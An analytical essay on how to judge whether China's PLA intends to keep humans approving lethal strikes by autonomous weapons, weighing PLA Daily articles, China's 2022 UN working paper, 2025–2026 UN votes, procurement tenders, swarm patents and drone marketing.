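In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, Kania (2021) wrote that the PLA's approach would probably differ from American efforts because of its strategic culture and organisation. Western armies tell junior officers what to achieve and leave them considerable freedom over how, a practice known as mission command, whereas the PLA prefers to decide centrally. A Chinese officer who lets a drone choose among targets may therefore be giving it more freedom than he has himself, while an American officer may be giving it discretion that a lieutenant already had. This means that Chinese writers who would leave tactics to machines are asking for a bigger change in their own army's habits than American writers with the same opinion would be.

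## Do these writings tell us what Chinese doctrine is?

A Chinese drone crew follows its commanders' orders and PLA regulations, not newspaper columns or journal articles. If the PLA has a rule on who must approve a strike, it is probably in regulations that the PLA doesn't publish. Outsiders have to guess what those regulations require, based on what Chinese officers write in public.

### From party theory to secret regulations

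Finkelstein (2021) points out in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* that the PLA has no single term for "doctrine" and instead uses "operations regulations", "operational methods" and "operations laws". The operations regulations come closest to doctrine in the sense of binding guidance on how to fight.

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a 2020 RAND study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, traces how the PLA arrives at such guidance. The process starts with the party's military theory, which combines the ideas of Marx, Mao and later Chinese leaders up to Xi. The Central Military Commission turns this theory into strategic guidelines on what kind of war to prepare for. Since 2015 that has been "informatized local wars", limited wars that depend on control of information. The commission and the PLA's Academy of Military Science then develop concepts for fighting such a war, and the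 binding version goes into the regulations.

Exercises help turn a concept into guidance. In 2011 and 2012, the PLA tested a concept called target-centric warfare, which concentrates attacks on the parts of an enemy force that hold the rest together. Commanders tried software that listed and graded targets. The PLA used the results in later exercises and in its training instructions.

The whole process can take decades. The commission issued its first regulations for joint operations, in which the army, navy and air force fight together, in 1999. According to Burke and colleagues, the PLA developed another generation of doctrine after 2004 but never formally issued it. The commission replaced the 1999 guidance in November 2020 with its Guidelines on Joint Operations, which still have the word "trial" in their title. An officer writing in 2010 could therefore have accurately described a doctrine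 that was in development but never took effect.

The PLA publicized the Guidelines heavily but did not release the text. Finkelstein read 37 articles about them and found that they mostly repeated the same official phrases, with descriptions that were "extremely superficial by design". He infers that the document deals with broad principles and with who commands whom. A rule on whether a drone needs approval to fire would more likely appear in a lower-level regulation for one service or weapon, which might not be publicized.

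Even a leaked regulation might not show how Chinese commanders would act. Officers from the commission's Joint Staff Department told state television that "regulations are orders", but that commanders must apply them flexibly because no text can cover every situation. In party language, an officer who ignores the Guidelines commits "liberalism", and one who applies them by rote commits "dogmatism". American commanders must likewise follow doctrine except in exceptional circumstances. If a Chinese regulation required an operator to approve every strike, and a captain under attack lost contact with his drones, he could conclude either that they must hold fire or that the situation allowed them to strike without approval.

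### Before the rule and after it

Newspaper essays, journal articles and textbooks all sit outside this chain of binding documents, although they can influence it or explain it.

| Text | Who produces it | Binding on units? | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party military theory | Party leaders | Yes, in general terms | Largely |
| Strategic guidelines | Central Military Commission | Yes | In outline |
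| Operations regulations | The commission and bodies below it | Yes | No |
| Textbooks | PLA academies | No | Often |
| Journal articles | Officers, engineers and academics | No | Often |
| *PLA Daily* essays | Contributors, with official approval | No | Yes |

An article can propose a rule or explain one that already exists. Lyons Jones and Davis (2020), in *China military watch*, an Australian think tank column, describe the PLA's official media as contributing to doctrine from a lower level. If they are right, many *PLA Daily* essays are proposals, which the commission can ignore.

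Textbooks are usually closer to the finished rules because academies use them to train future commanders. Burke and colleagues consider the PLA's teaching materials on campaigns "clearly representative of doctrine". But they also say they can't tell whether the classified regulations match the open literature. Their view of the teaching materials depends on such a match, so it is better to treat it as an informed guess.

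Textbooks also go out of date. *People's Liberation Army* (McCauley, 2023), a US Army briefing on how Chinese ground forces conduct campaigns, draws on a textbook from 2006, fourteen years older than the Guidelines, though its subtitle describes the doctrine as "in transition". Analysts may have nothing newer to use, but a book from 2006 is unlikely to contain rules for drones that recognise ships.

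Researchers can also interpret the open literature differently. Burke and colleagues read target-centric warfare as favouring more delegation of decisions to junior commanders, though they doubt that this will take hold. Mayer reads the 2020 strategy textbook as describing the use of AI to speed up centralised decisions. The PLA may have changed its position, or it may want different things at different levels, but it is hard to tell without access to the regulations.

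A real rule may still leave traces. Within a few months of the Guidelines coming out, dozens of articles repeated nearly identical phrases, which is a decent sign that they drew on a common document. Researchers could check whether articles on the commander's authority over AI have ever appeared in a similar burst. When the PLA issued its 1999 regulations, CNA also expected changes to field training, military school curricula and personnel requirements. If the PLA now required approval for each drone strike, crews would have to practise requesting it while their radios were being jammed, and a report on an exercise might mention this.

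### Chinese articles about America

In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, a short review in *Frontiers in Big Data*, Metcalf (2022) looked for the PLA's position on the ethics of military AI and found plenty of Chinese research but no public official policy. The PLA treats its specific plans for new technology as state secrets, and recommending a policy is the party's prerogative. An officer who worries about who will answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes may therefore summarise Western scholars who share that worry and leave readers to conclude that the PLA should worry too, instead of saying so directly.

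One of Metcalf's examples is a 2021 article on lethal autonomous weapons by two scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. The PLA funded the research, but the article cites only foreign publications. The scientists concluded that the best weapon at present combines humans and machines. They may have used foreign scholars as cover for their own doubts, or they may have cited them because much of the academic debate on these weapons is in English and researchers everywhere cite it.

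Major General Chen Rongdi, of the Academy of Military Science, wrote that American forces needed almost 40 years and "countless struggles between services" to settle how to command joint operations. Finkelstein takes this as a warning that the PLA's own reforms will be slow. He is surely right, since Chen wrote a few paragraphs later that joint operations were not easy to achieve. This case is easier to interpret than most, because authors who hint at something usually don't confirm it.

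PLA writers' habit of describing American plans can make China look either more or less willing to let machines kill than it is. Suppose a PLA officer writes that American swarms will select their own targets and strike without waiting for an operator. If a translated excerpt omits the word "American", the sentence appears to describe a Chinese plan. Even with the full text, a reader may not know whether the officer is reporting on a rival, warning about a threat or hinting that the PLA should build the same thing.

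Readers can just as easily overestimate Chinese restraint by counting every article on American fears about drones as evidence of it. An article on the fear that nobody will be accountable for a drone's errors could be a disguised Chinese objection, but it could also be an ordinary literature review or a study of an American weakness that China might exploit.

The PLA's vocabulary can also make it hard to tell Chinese doctrine from American. The Chinese title of the 2020 Guidelines uses the word *gangyao*, meaning a document that sets out essentials. According to Finkelstein, the PLA also uses this word for the US Army's 1993 operations manual and for the main American publication on joint operations, so a footnote to "the operations *gangyao*" might refer to an American document.

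Readers can avoid some of these errors by checking whether each sentence is about "our army" (我军) or "the US army" (美军), and whether the author recommends anything. Metcalf also advises comparing several sources before deciding what an indirect passage means.

He has to speculate in places himself. He writes that current PLA doctrine does not accept an operator handing control of a weapon to AI, but cites no regulation as evidence. He also expects the PLA to field autonomous weapons once it can control them to its satisfaction, whatever it says in public. This prediction is plausible, but he bases it largely on his belief that every military wants state-of-the-art weapons, which would apply equally to the United States.

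### Commitment, sincerity and silence

Lim counted *PLA Daily* articles and considers the newspaper's insistence on human command evidence of "institutional commitment" but not of sincerity. The PLA has repeatedly authorised this position and has declined to revise it. But a general who expects drones to fire without approval one day can still let the newspaper print that the commander decides.

The commitment has some value because officers have read the same message for years, and the PLA would have to explain an open reversal. But "final authority" is vague enough that the PLA could let a drone choose among ships without contradicting its newspaper.

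Official permission to print an article doesn't always mean endorsement. Metcalf describes a March 2021 column in *PLA Daily* on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. One contributor, Liang, expected them to conduct nearly all combat eventually. The other, Hong, argued that humans must control the "right to fire". The editors approved both and told readers that many questions remained open. An analyst who quoted only one contributor could present the column as proof of either Chinese recklessness or Chinese caution.

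Silence is even harder to interpret. Lim offers two explanations for why the newspaper hasn't connected Xi's purges with false data for military AI. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, or the institution may not have recognised it. Open sources can't show which is true. Lim thinks the silence matters even if officers see the connection, because an army can't debate a problem in its press if it can't name it there.

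His distinction also applies, with some changes, to the missing rule on what a weapon should do when it finds a target and can't reach its operator. The PLA is unlikely to have overlooked the problem, since Chinese engineers write at length about jamming and lost links. It may have a rule but keep it secret for ordinary military reasons, because no armed force wants an enemy to know that jamming its drones will send them home. Officers could still debate such a rule in classified documents, whereas criticising Xi's purges may be dangerous even there. Or the PLA may not have decided on a rule. The silence would be the same in each case, so it is poor evidence for any of these explanations.

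### How much is an article worth?

Some invented numbers can show how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the PLA intends to have a person approve lethal strikes.

Suppose the chance that *PLA Daily* would affirm human authority is 0.95 if China means it and 0.80 if it doesn't. The second figure is high because the message costs the PLA nothing, reassures its officers and leaves room for interpretation. Starting from even odds, the probability that China means it, given that the newspaper affirms human authority, is

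0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54.

The newspaper's coverage is what one would expect if the PLA were sincere, but it would probably be the same if the PLA were not. It therefore raises the probability that the PLA is sincere only from 50% to about 54%.

Now suppose a training manual came to light that required approval of each strike. Say the chance of finding such a manual is 0.6 if China means it and 0.1 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that China means it would rise to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The manual would be much stronger evidence because a PLA that planned to strike without approval would have little reason to train its crews to wait for it. It still wouldn't be proof, since it might cover only peacetime patrols or a single type of drone.

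| Illustrative evidence | Chance if China means it | Chance if it doesn't | Belief that China means it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* affirms human authority | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| *PLA Daily* stops affirming it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| A manual requires approval of each strike | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| An article predicts strikes without approval | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |
| A manual permits strikes without approval | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |

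With these numbers, it would be far more informative if the newspaper dropped its usual message than if it went on repeating it.

Twenty articles that repeat an approved formula may provide little more evidence than one. If they were independent, and each was as strong as the first, they would raise confidence in a claim from 50% to about 97%. But the articles share an owner, a system of approval and a stock of phrases, and the 37 that Finkelstein read were largely one announcement in many versions.

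### The same test for hawkish quotations

*PLA Daily* published more than 2,500 articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems in 2025. In a collection that large, somebody will probably predict that machines will kill without human approval, whatever the PLA intends. In the table, finding one such article lowers belief that China is sincere about human control by only two percentage points. It would be stronger evidence if many authors who didn't share a source recommended letting machines kill without approval, or if the author had helped draft regulations.

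A small sample of articles can mislead. Lyons Jones and Davis, for example, quoted a 2019 *PLA Daily* article predicting that humans and machines together would change warfare in ways that are hard to estimate, and wrote that it wasn't clear whether China considered the ethical and legal questions that Western forces debate. Yet about six months earlier, the same newspaper had printed an article, summarised by Metcalf, on the "ethical black hole" of intelligentized warfare. It warned that such weapons would make war easier to start and that responsibility for mistakes would be spread among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. That article isn't doctrine either, but it shows that Chinese military writers had discussed these questions.

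Arms sellers have a different reason to sound bold, which is to impress buyers, some of whom are foreign governments with their own rules. A company that advertises a drone as fully autonomous would probably do so whether or not the PLA let the drone fire without approval. A technical specification deserves more weight than a slogan, because an engineer at the company may know much more than a newspaper columnist about what the drone can do. But the specification would be evidence only about the machine, not about the orders a Chinese crew receives.

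Other quotations are forecasts about distant decades. Burke and colleagues describe Chinese strategists who look ahead to 2050 and imagine wars between rival algorithms, but they also found that most PLA scholars did not expect AI to replace human commanders completely. The PLA took 21 years to replace its first joint doctrine, and at that pace it would write another version around 2041. A prediction about 2050 may therefore describe a war fought under regulations not yet drafted, so it is weak evidence of what a drone crew is allowed to do today.

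## What does China promise other governments about human control?

The PLA keeps its operations regulations secret, but China's diplomats regularly tell other governments how much control people should have over autonomous weapons, mainly in the UN expert group. The papers they submit there don't bind drone crews. But they are declared policy because they come from the government, and other governments can quote them back to Beijing.

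### From a ban on use to two kinds of weapon

In April 2018, Chinese delegates told the expert group that China wanted a protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would have covered only use, so it was narrower than the outright ban campaigners want, though it sounded similar. A navy could have designed, tested and bought a thousand hunter drones without breaking the rule until it used them, and by then it would probably be at war and strongly tempted to do so.

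In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader document on military AI, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. According to China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the position paper asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. "Hegemony" is Beijing's usual word for American dominance. These demands concern how great powers should behave and don't establish who has to approve a shot.

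China made its most detailed statement the following August, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It opposed general restrictions because these could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting of the weapons convention that November, adds little. Most of it concerns landmines, cooperation and procedure. Its one paragraph on military AI calls for compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, but mentions neither human control nor a ban. China probably had not weakened its position, however. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026)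 that China kept its 2022 criteria for a ban throughout the expert group's 2025 sessions.

### Five features, all at once

In the 2022 paper, China gave an unacceptable weapon five basic features:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other sufficient means, to kill.
- Full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
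- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Uncontrolled evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that countries could consider a treaty to ban weapons with all five.

The drone that hunts destroyers in a strait for twelve hours, picking its own targets, is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But if the captain who launched it has an abort command, the ban clearly does not cover it. Although the drone is lethal, the captain can stop it, it attacks only what it identifies as a destroyer, and its software does not change during the flight.

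| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves beyond expectations | Within the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter drone with a working abort command | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same drone after jamming cuts its link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same jammed drone with software that unexpectedly teaches itself new tactics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
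| A machine that kills everyone it meets, teaches itself new tactics and cannot be switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban would not cover the jammed drone, which is the kind of weapon most people have in mind when they worry about taking humans out of the loop. Even the drone that teaches itself new tactics would remain legal as long as it tried to attack only destroyers.

The ban would change almost nothing because it covers only weapons with indiscriminate effects. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal under the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would also be useless to most armed forces, since it might sink their own ships.

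China cited the international ban on blinding lasers as a model. That ban covered weapons that armies wanted, including China's own ZM-87, whereas no armed force would have to cancel a comparable programme to comply with a ban on weapons with all five features.

The paper leaves room for negotiation. China wrote that the features of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" these five, and it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. A negotiator could use that wording to widen the ban, or to narrow it further by adding a sixth condition.

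### The drone that fits neither category

China's standard for acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may have a high degree of autonomy, but they must be "always under human control", people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. The captain's drone would meet this standard if its abort command works and it can reliably distinguish a destroyer from a ferry.

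China's official position calls for a human on the loop, which means a weapon may attack without approval as long as somebody can stop it. *PLA Daily* usually describes delegation to machines in the same way.

Once jamming cuts the link, the drone no longer counts as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. It doesn't count as unacceptable either, because it still attacks only destroyers, and the paper has no rule for weapons that fit neither category.

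Read literally, though, "at any time" would require a drone that can't receive a stop order to hold fire, a question the newspaper and the journals left open. Its designer could program it to fly home. That would be a strict rule, since a force most wants its drones to keep fighting when they are being jammed. It would also be hard to reconcile with the fire-and-forget missiles that Kania's missile designer expected.

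Nobody can apply the phrase quite that literally, because no one can call back an ordinary missile half a second before it hits. Governments would have to decide how long a weapon may be out of contact, such as ten seconds or twelve hours. China would leave such decisions to individual countries, which would choose measures "based on their own national situation". The PLA could therefore decide that twelve hours without contact was acceptable, and other governments would have no agreed rule to hold it to.

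### A real fear or a convenient definition?

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, quotes researchers who interviewed members of the Chinese delegation and found that some did not think the definition was narrow. These delegates thought technology was advancing so quickly that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. American officials say something similar about China.

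A narrow ban can also be good tactics. The weapons convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, and a narrow ban is more likely to pass than a broad one. A broad ban might cover ships' automatic missile defences, which few navies would give up. Countries could start with the machines that frighten everybody and extend the list later.

Mako is much more critical, arguing that requiring all five features together excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing, and that the position suits Beijing because it carries so little risk. China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which means after governments have agreed on definitions and scope. But governments disagree about China's own definition, among other things, so China can help delay the agreement it says it is waiting for.

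He also points out that as a party to Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of its new weapons, but it reveals very little about how it does so. He adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

Both readings could be true, since a diplomat may sincerely fear an American machine that nobody can stop and also be pleased that China would give up nothing by banning it. But if China had meant its narrow ban as a first step, it might have proposed a second, or at least offered the more specific criteria it had asked for. By Mako's account, China's threshold for a ban was the same in 2025 as in 2022. This favours the sceptics only slightly, because American and Russian opposition to binding rules gave China little reason to offer more.

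There may also be no single Chinese view. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) examines the practices of Chinese actors in diplomacy, defence, science and technology, and the economy. It finds that these groups' practices compete, and that each produces its own understanding of how much control people should keep and how much autonomy machines should have. The paper argues that this competition pulls the official position in different directions, and that this explains why China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover.

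For example, a diplomat, a naval officer, an engineer and an exporter might all agree that the captain's drone should be "under human control". The diplomat might mean that some officer must answer for what it does, and the naval officer that it stays inside the strait. The engineer might mean that the abort command works in tests, and the exporter that the customer can choose whether to require approval for each strike. All four would be honest, but only the exporter has considered a human in the loop.

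If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, a diplomatic paper is weaker evidence about the PLA than it first appears. The PLA does not answer to the Foreign Ministry, and its officers may understand a phrase from the Geneva talks differently from the diplomats who wrote it.

### Nuclear weapons and *The Terminator*

China's clearest promise covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This is more specific than a promise of "human control" over weapons in general because it identifies a particular decision that humans must make.

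The promise was also easy for Xi to make, since it leaves the decision with him. It doesn't cover the information he would base that decision on. If warning software reports forty incoming missiles and he has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but the report could be wrong. The promise also doesn't apply to drones with conventional warheads.

A March 2026 statement from the Chinese defence ministry sounds much more general. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said the world of *The Terminator* could one day come true, according to TRT World. He added that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

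Jiang was criticising the United States in response to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. In the same statement, he condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had claimed that American forces used AI extensively in their offensives against Venezuela and Iran. A spokesman criticising the United States for its military use of AI would probably condemn killer algorithms whatever the PLA planned to do with its own.

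Jiang's complaint doesn't fit well with China's proposed ban. He objected to AI that "excessively" affects decisions about war, which could include software that only advises a commander. But such software would lack most of the five features in the ban's definition. If Beijing wanted to outlaw what it accuses the Americans of doing, it would need a far broader definition.

The statement still has some value. The defence ministry speaks publicly for the PLA, so American diplomats could quote Jiang if a Chinese drone ever killed people without anyone's approval. That would embarrass Beijing, but the embarrassment would matter little to a government that thinks it needs the drone to win a war.

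### China abstains and the United States votes no

China was less opposed than the United States to an agreement on autonomous weapons when the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the issue in November 2025. The resolution urged countries to finish drafting the elements of such an agreement. According to Mako, 156 states voted in favour and China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against.

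In October 2026, the committee went further and called for negotiations. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, with China among nine abstentions, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) also reported.

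The United States objected specifically to binding rules. In a paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that countries could apply such a document immediately and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if forces used it properly.

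| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be a binding treaty? | Yes, "when conditions are ripe" | No, a non-binding document is better |
| Vote of November 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| Vote of October 2026 | Abstained | Against |
| Is "human control" the right standard? | Yes | Opposed the term in March 2026 |
| Should humans decide on nuclear use? | Yes | Yes |

In March, the American delegation reportedly wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care". A government that expects lawyers to hold it to a phrase may argue harder over the wording than one that plans to interpret the phrase itself, so China may look stricter here than it is.

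The votes show that China is less openly hostile to international limits than the United States is, but they don't show which country's drones would attack only with human permission.

### Three-thirty on a Saturday morning

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference, where they had to decide whether to start negotiating. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, no other state supported the demand, so China did not back its partner.

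Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the text weakened in closed meetings. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., both were gone, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

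The expert group has until 2028 to write that instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States and doesn't mention China. China may have been willing to negotiate, or glad to let Russia do the objecting. It has long called the convention the best forum for these talks, and this conference shows why that preference carries little risk. The convention needs consensus, so China can support a treaty in principle without having to sign one as long as two other powers oppose binding rules.

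The conference also endorsed the elements the expert group had agreed on in September, which neither China nor the United States blocked. 日本時事新聞 reports that these cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. The captain's drone fits that description, even with its abort command, so China has accepted a much broader description of autonomous weapons than the one it wanted to use for a ban. But the description only identifies the weapons under discussion, and the Red Cross complained that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit.

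Under the September elements, governments should use these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to stop the weapons "as far as is feasible". That is weaker than the "at any time" of China's 2022 paper. If jamming prevented the captain from stopping his drone, he could argue that stopping it was not feasible. The drone could keep hunting destroyers in the strait until its twelve hours ran out, provided its attacks complied with the laws of war.

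China and the United States could agree on stricter limits between themselves without Russia's consent. At a lecture in Beijing in June, Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define, and said he would like the two countries to take it up. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

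In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. They could usefully discuss what an armed drone should do if it loses contact with its operator during a standoff. China's 2022 standard, read strictly, already implies that the drone should hold fire. A Chinese offer to write that into an agreement would be much better evidence of restraint than another abstention.

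## What do Chinese weapons, tests and purchases show?

In its 2022 paper, China told other governments that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. Such a weapon needs a stop command and a radio that can receive it, and the PLA has to pay for both, so its purchases and weapons might show more than China's diplomacy does. They show a lot about what the PLA wants its machines to be able to do, but much less about when the machines may fire.

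### Nine thousand requests

The largest public collection of evidence comes from the PLA's advertisements for suppliers. Probasco and colleagues based their study on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests into English, and the researchers then read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. Most of the requests they analysed had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, so many were probably for experiments.

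American targeting manuals divide an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose the weapon and timing, engage, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps. It wanted software to combine radar, satellite and video data, recognise ships using several sensors at once, identify submarines by their sound, and spot camouflaged soldiers. A few requests concerned damage assessment.

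Human approval would normally come at the fourth or fifth step. The PLA would want all this software whether or not it required human approval for strikes. If an officer had to approve every strike, he would use the software to understand what he was approving.

Some requests did concern how weapons operate after launch. One was for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and others were for improvements to torpedo homing. But a torpedo that filters out a misleading echo and continues towards the submarine its crew selected has not selected its own target.

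None of the requests the researchers quote specifies whether a person must approve a strike. The closest is for a system to coordinate autonomous machines, with feedback on "human or agent scheduling". This suggests that either a person or a program might assign the tasks. But the request is at least partly about simulation models, and assigning a task is not the same as giving permission to fire.

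This silence is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, where a rule on approval would be most likely to appear, and they had no access to classified documents. The PLA seems to have published the requests largely to attract companies from outside the traditional arms industry, and a company can improve a weapon's camera without knowing the rules for using the weapon. Other researchers can't easily search these requests for a rule, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

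This study largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. The best-known finding about swarms comes from a Foreign Affairs article that the same three researchers published in March 2026, based on requests from the previous three years. They wrote that the PLA was working on drone swarms able to "identify, track, and coordinate attacks on an adversary". They quoted no specification and did not say who would approve the attacks. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, The Decoder's summary of the article, described the drones as able to do these things "independently". The added word makes it sound as if the documents rule out human approval, which the original sentence leaves open.

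A published tender doesn't necessarily mean the PLA bought the system or ever will, according to Sam Bresnick, one of the three researchers. Contract awards are better evidence of what it buys. An earlier CSET study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. At least 1,560 organisations won one, but eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The PLA therefore still relies heavily on its established suppliers, with whom it can discuss sensitive requirements in private.

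### Five hawks, five doves

In a computer simulation at Beihang University, a Chinese university with close military ties, five defending drones destroyed five attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers had studied how hawks pick out their prey, and trained the defenders to isolate and destroy the most vulnerable attacker. They trained the attackers to dodge like doves. The engineers received a patent for the method in April 2024.

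The Wall Street Journal investigation *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026) made the simulation famous. The Israeli newspaper Globes published the investigation in Hebrew. The Journal's reporters reviewed patent applications, tenders and scientific papers, and concluded that the PLA was focusing intensely on using AI to run swarms of drones, robot dogs and other machines with minimal human input.

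The doves fell at about one a second. An officer who needed eight seconds to approve each shot would still have been deciding whether to shoot the first dove when the last one fell. If real swarms ever fight like this, nobody will approve individual shots. But the drones were shooting at other drones, so even a fully automatic fight of this kind would not involve a decision to kill a person. An officer could also approve the whole fight before it started, much as a ship's captain switches on an automatic gun.

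The simulation also doesn't show that real drones could do this. A simulation can give every drone the exact position of all the others. Justin Bradley, an expert on autonomous systems who spoke to the Journal, said that real drones are bad at sensing where the others are, so current swarms rely almost entirely on radio messages that an enemy can easily jam. He considered the Beihang work a fairly small advance, although its model of how drones fly was more realistic than those in similar studies. Duan Haibin, the professor who led the work, has said that Chinese researchers are trying to imitate the eyes of eagles and fruit flies to solve the perception problem.

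Since the start of 2022, Chinese defence companies, military institutes and universities with military links have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence. The Journal found only about 60 in the United States, and Chinese organisations had filed at least ten of those.

Part of this gap arises because Chinese universities give patent applications more weight than American universities do when judging scientists. China also has more reason to be interested in swarms. Stacie Pettyjohn, of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that Chinese factories make more than 80% of the world's small drones, so it makes sense for the PLA to look for ways to use them in large numbers.

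A patent has to describe something new that works, but it doesn't have to say who will be allowed to use it or when. The hawk algorithm could choose a target and attack at once, or it could highlight the weakest attacker on a screen and wait for an officer to press a button. The patent is good evidence that Beihang's engineers want drones to be able to choose targets in a dogfight, but it doesn't show that the PLA would let them do so without an officer's approval.

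### The Blowfish brochure

The most often repeated example of a Chinese killer robot is the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone that the company Ziyan sells with missiles or machine guns. The claim that it is autonomous goes back to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Gregory Allen wrote after four trips to China for AI conferences and meetings with officials. Allen reported that China exported the Blowfish and that it was advertised as having "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes".

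Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned about autonomous Chinese drones nine months later, and Kania thought he may have been referring to a Ziyan product. If so, his warning and Allen's report are both based on the same company's marketing and don't count as independent evidence.

That marketing is also ambiguous. Ziyan claimed that the Blowfish "autonomously performs complex combat missions", including precision strikes. Suppose an operator marks a truck on a screen, and the helicopter then flies to it, avoids a power line, holds steady and fires. A salesman could fairly call most of that mission autonomous even though a human chose the target, and he could use the same words for a helicopter that found the truck by itself.

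The claim that the Blowfish drone can select and attack a target without human approval has been repeated for seven years, but there seems to be no public record of it doing so in a test or battle. So far, the claim is evidence only that a Chinese company thought autonomy would sell. A sale to a foreign army wouldn't confirm it, and neither would a video of a successful strike, because someone off camera might have approved the attack. Confirmation would require the drone's mission log or a credible witness from the crew.

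### Wolves, trucks and a missing signal

China has shown much more impressive hardware since 2025. The military parade in Beijing that September included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. It also featured "robot wolves", which are larger, armed versions of robot dogs. In December, state media reported the first flight of the Jiutian, a huge drone that releases swarms of smaller ones in the air.

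In 2024, state television showed a truck-mounted launcher called Swarm 1. One truck can launch up to 48 drones, and several trucks together can launch up to 200. The drones then split up to scout, strike or deceive the enemy. This doesn't mean the drones pick their own targets. T2COM (2025), a US Army publication on Chinese drones, describes how large reconnaissance drones could find Taiwanese radars and artillery and send their positions to small one-way attack drones launched from trucks. The attack drones might then need to do little more than fly to given coordinates. An officer could check each position before it is sent, or software could send it without a check.

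The makers and officials who present these machines rarely mention who authorises them to fire. China South Industries Group, the state-owned company that makes the robot wolves, told state media it was working to link wolf packs with aerial swarms to create a "new model" of cooperative combat. China's defence ministry didn't respond to the Journal's questions. Zeng Yi, an executive at another large arms maker, came closer to the subject when he said that AI may completely change a command structure that humans now dominate, but his prediction was about headquarters rather than who authorises a weapon to fire.

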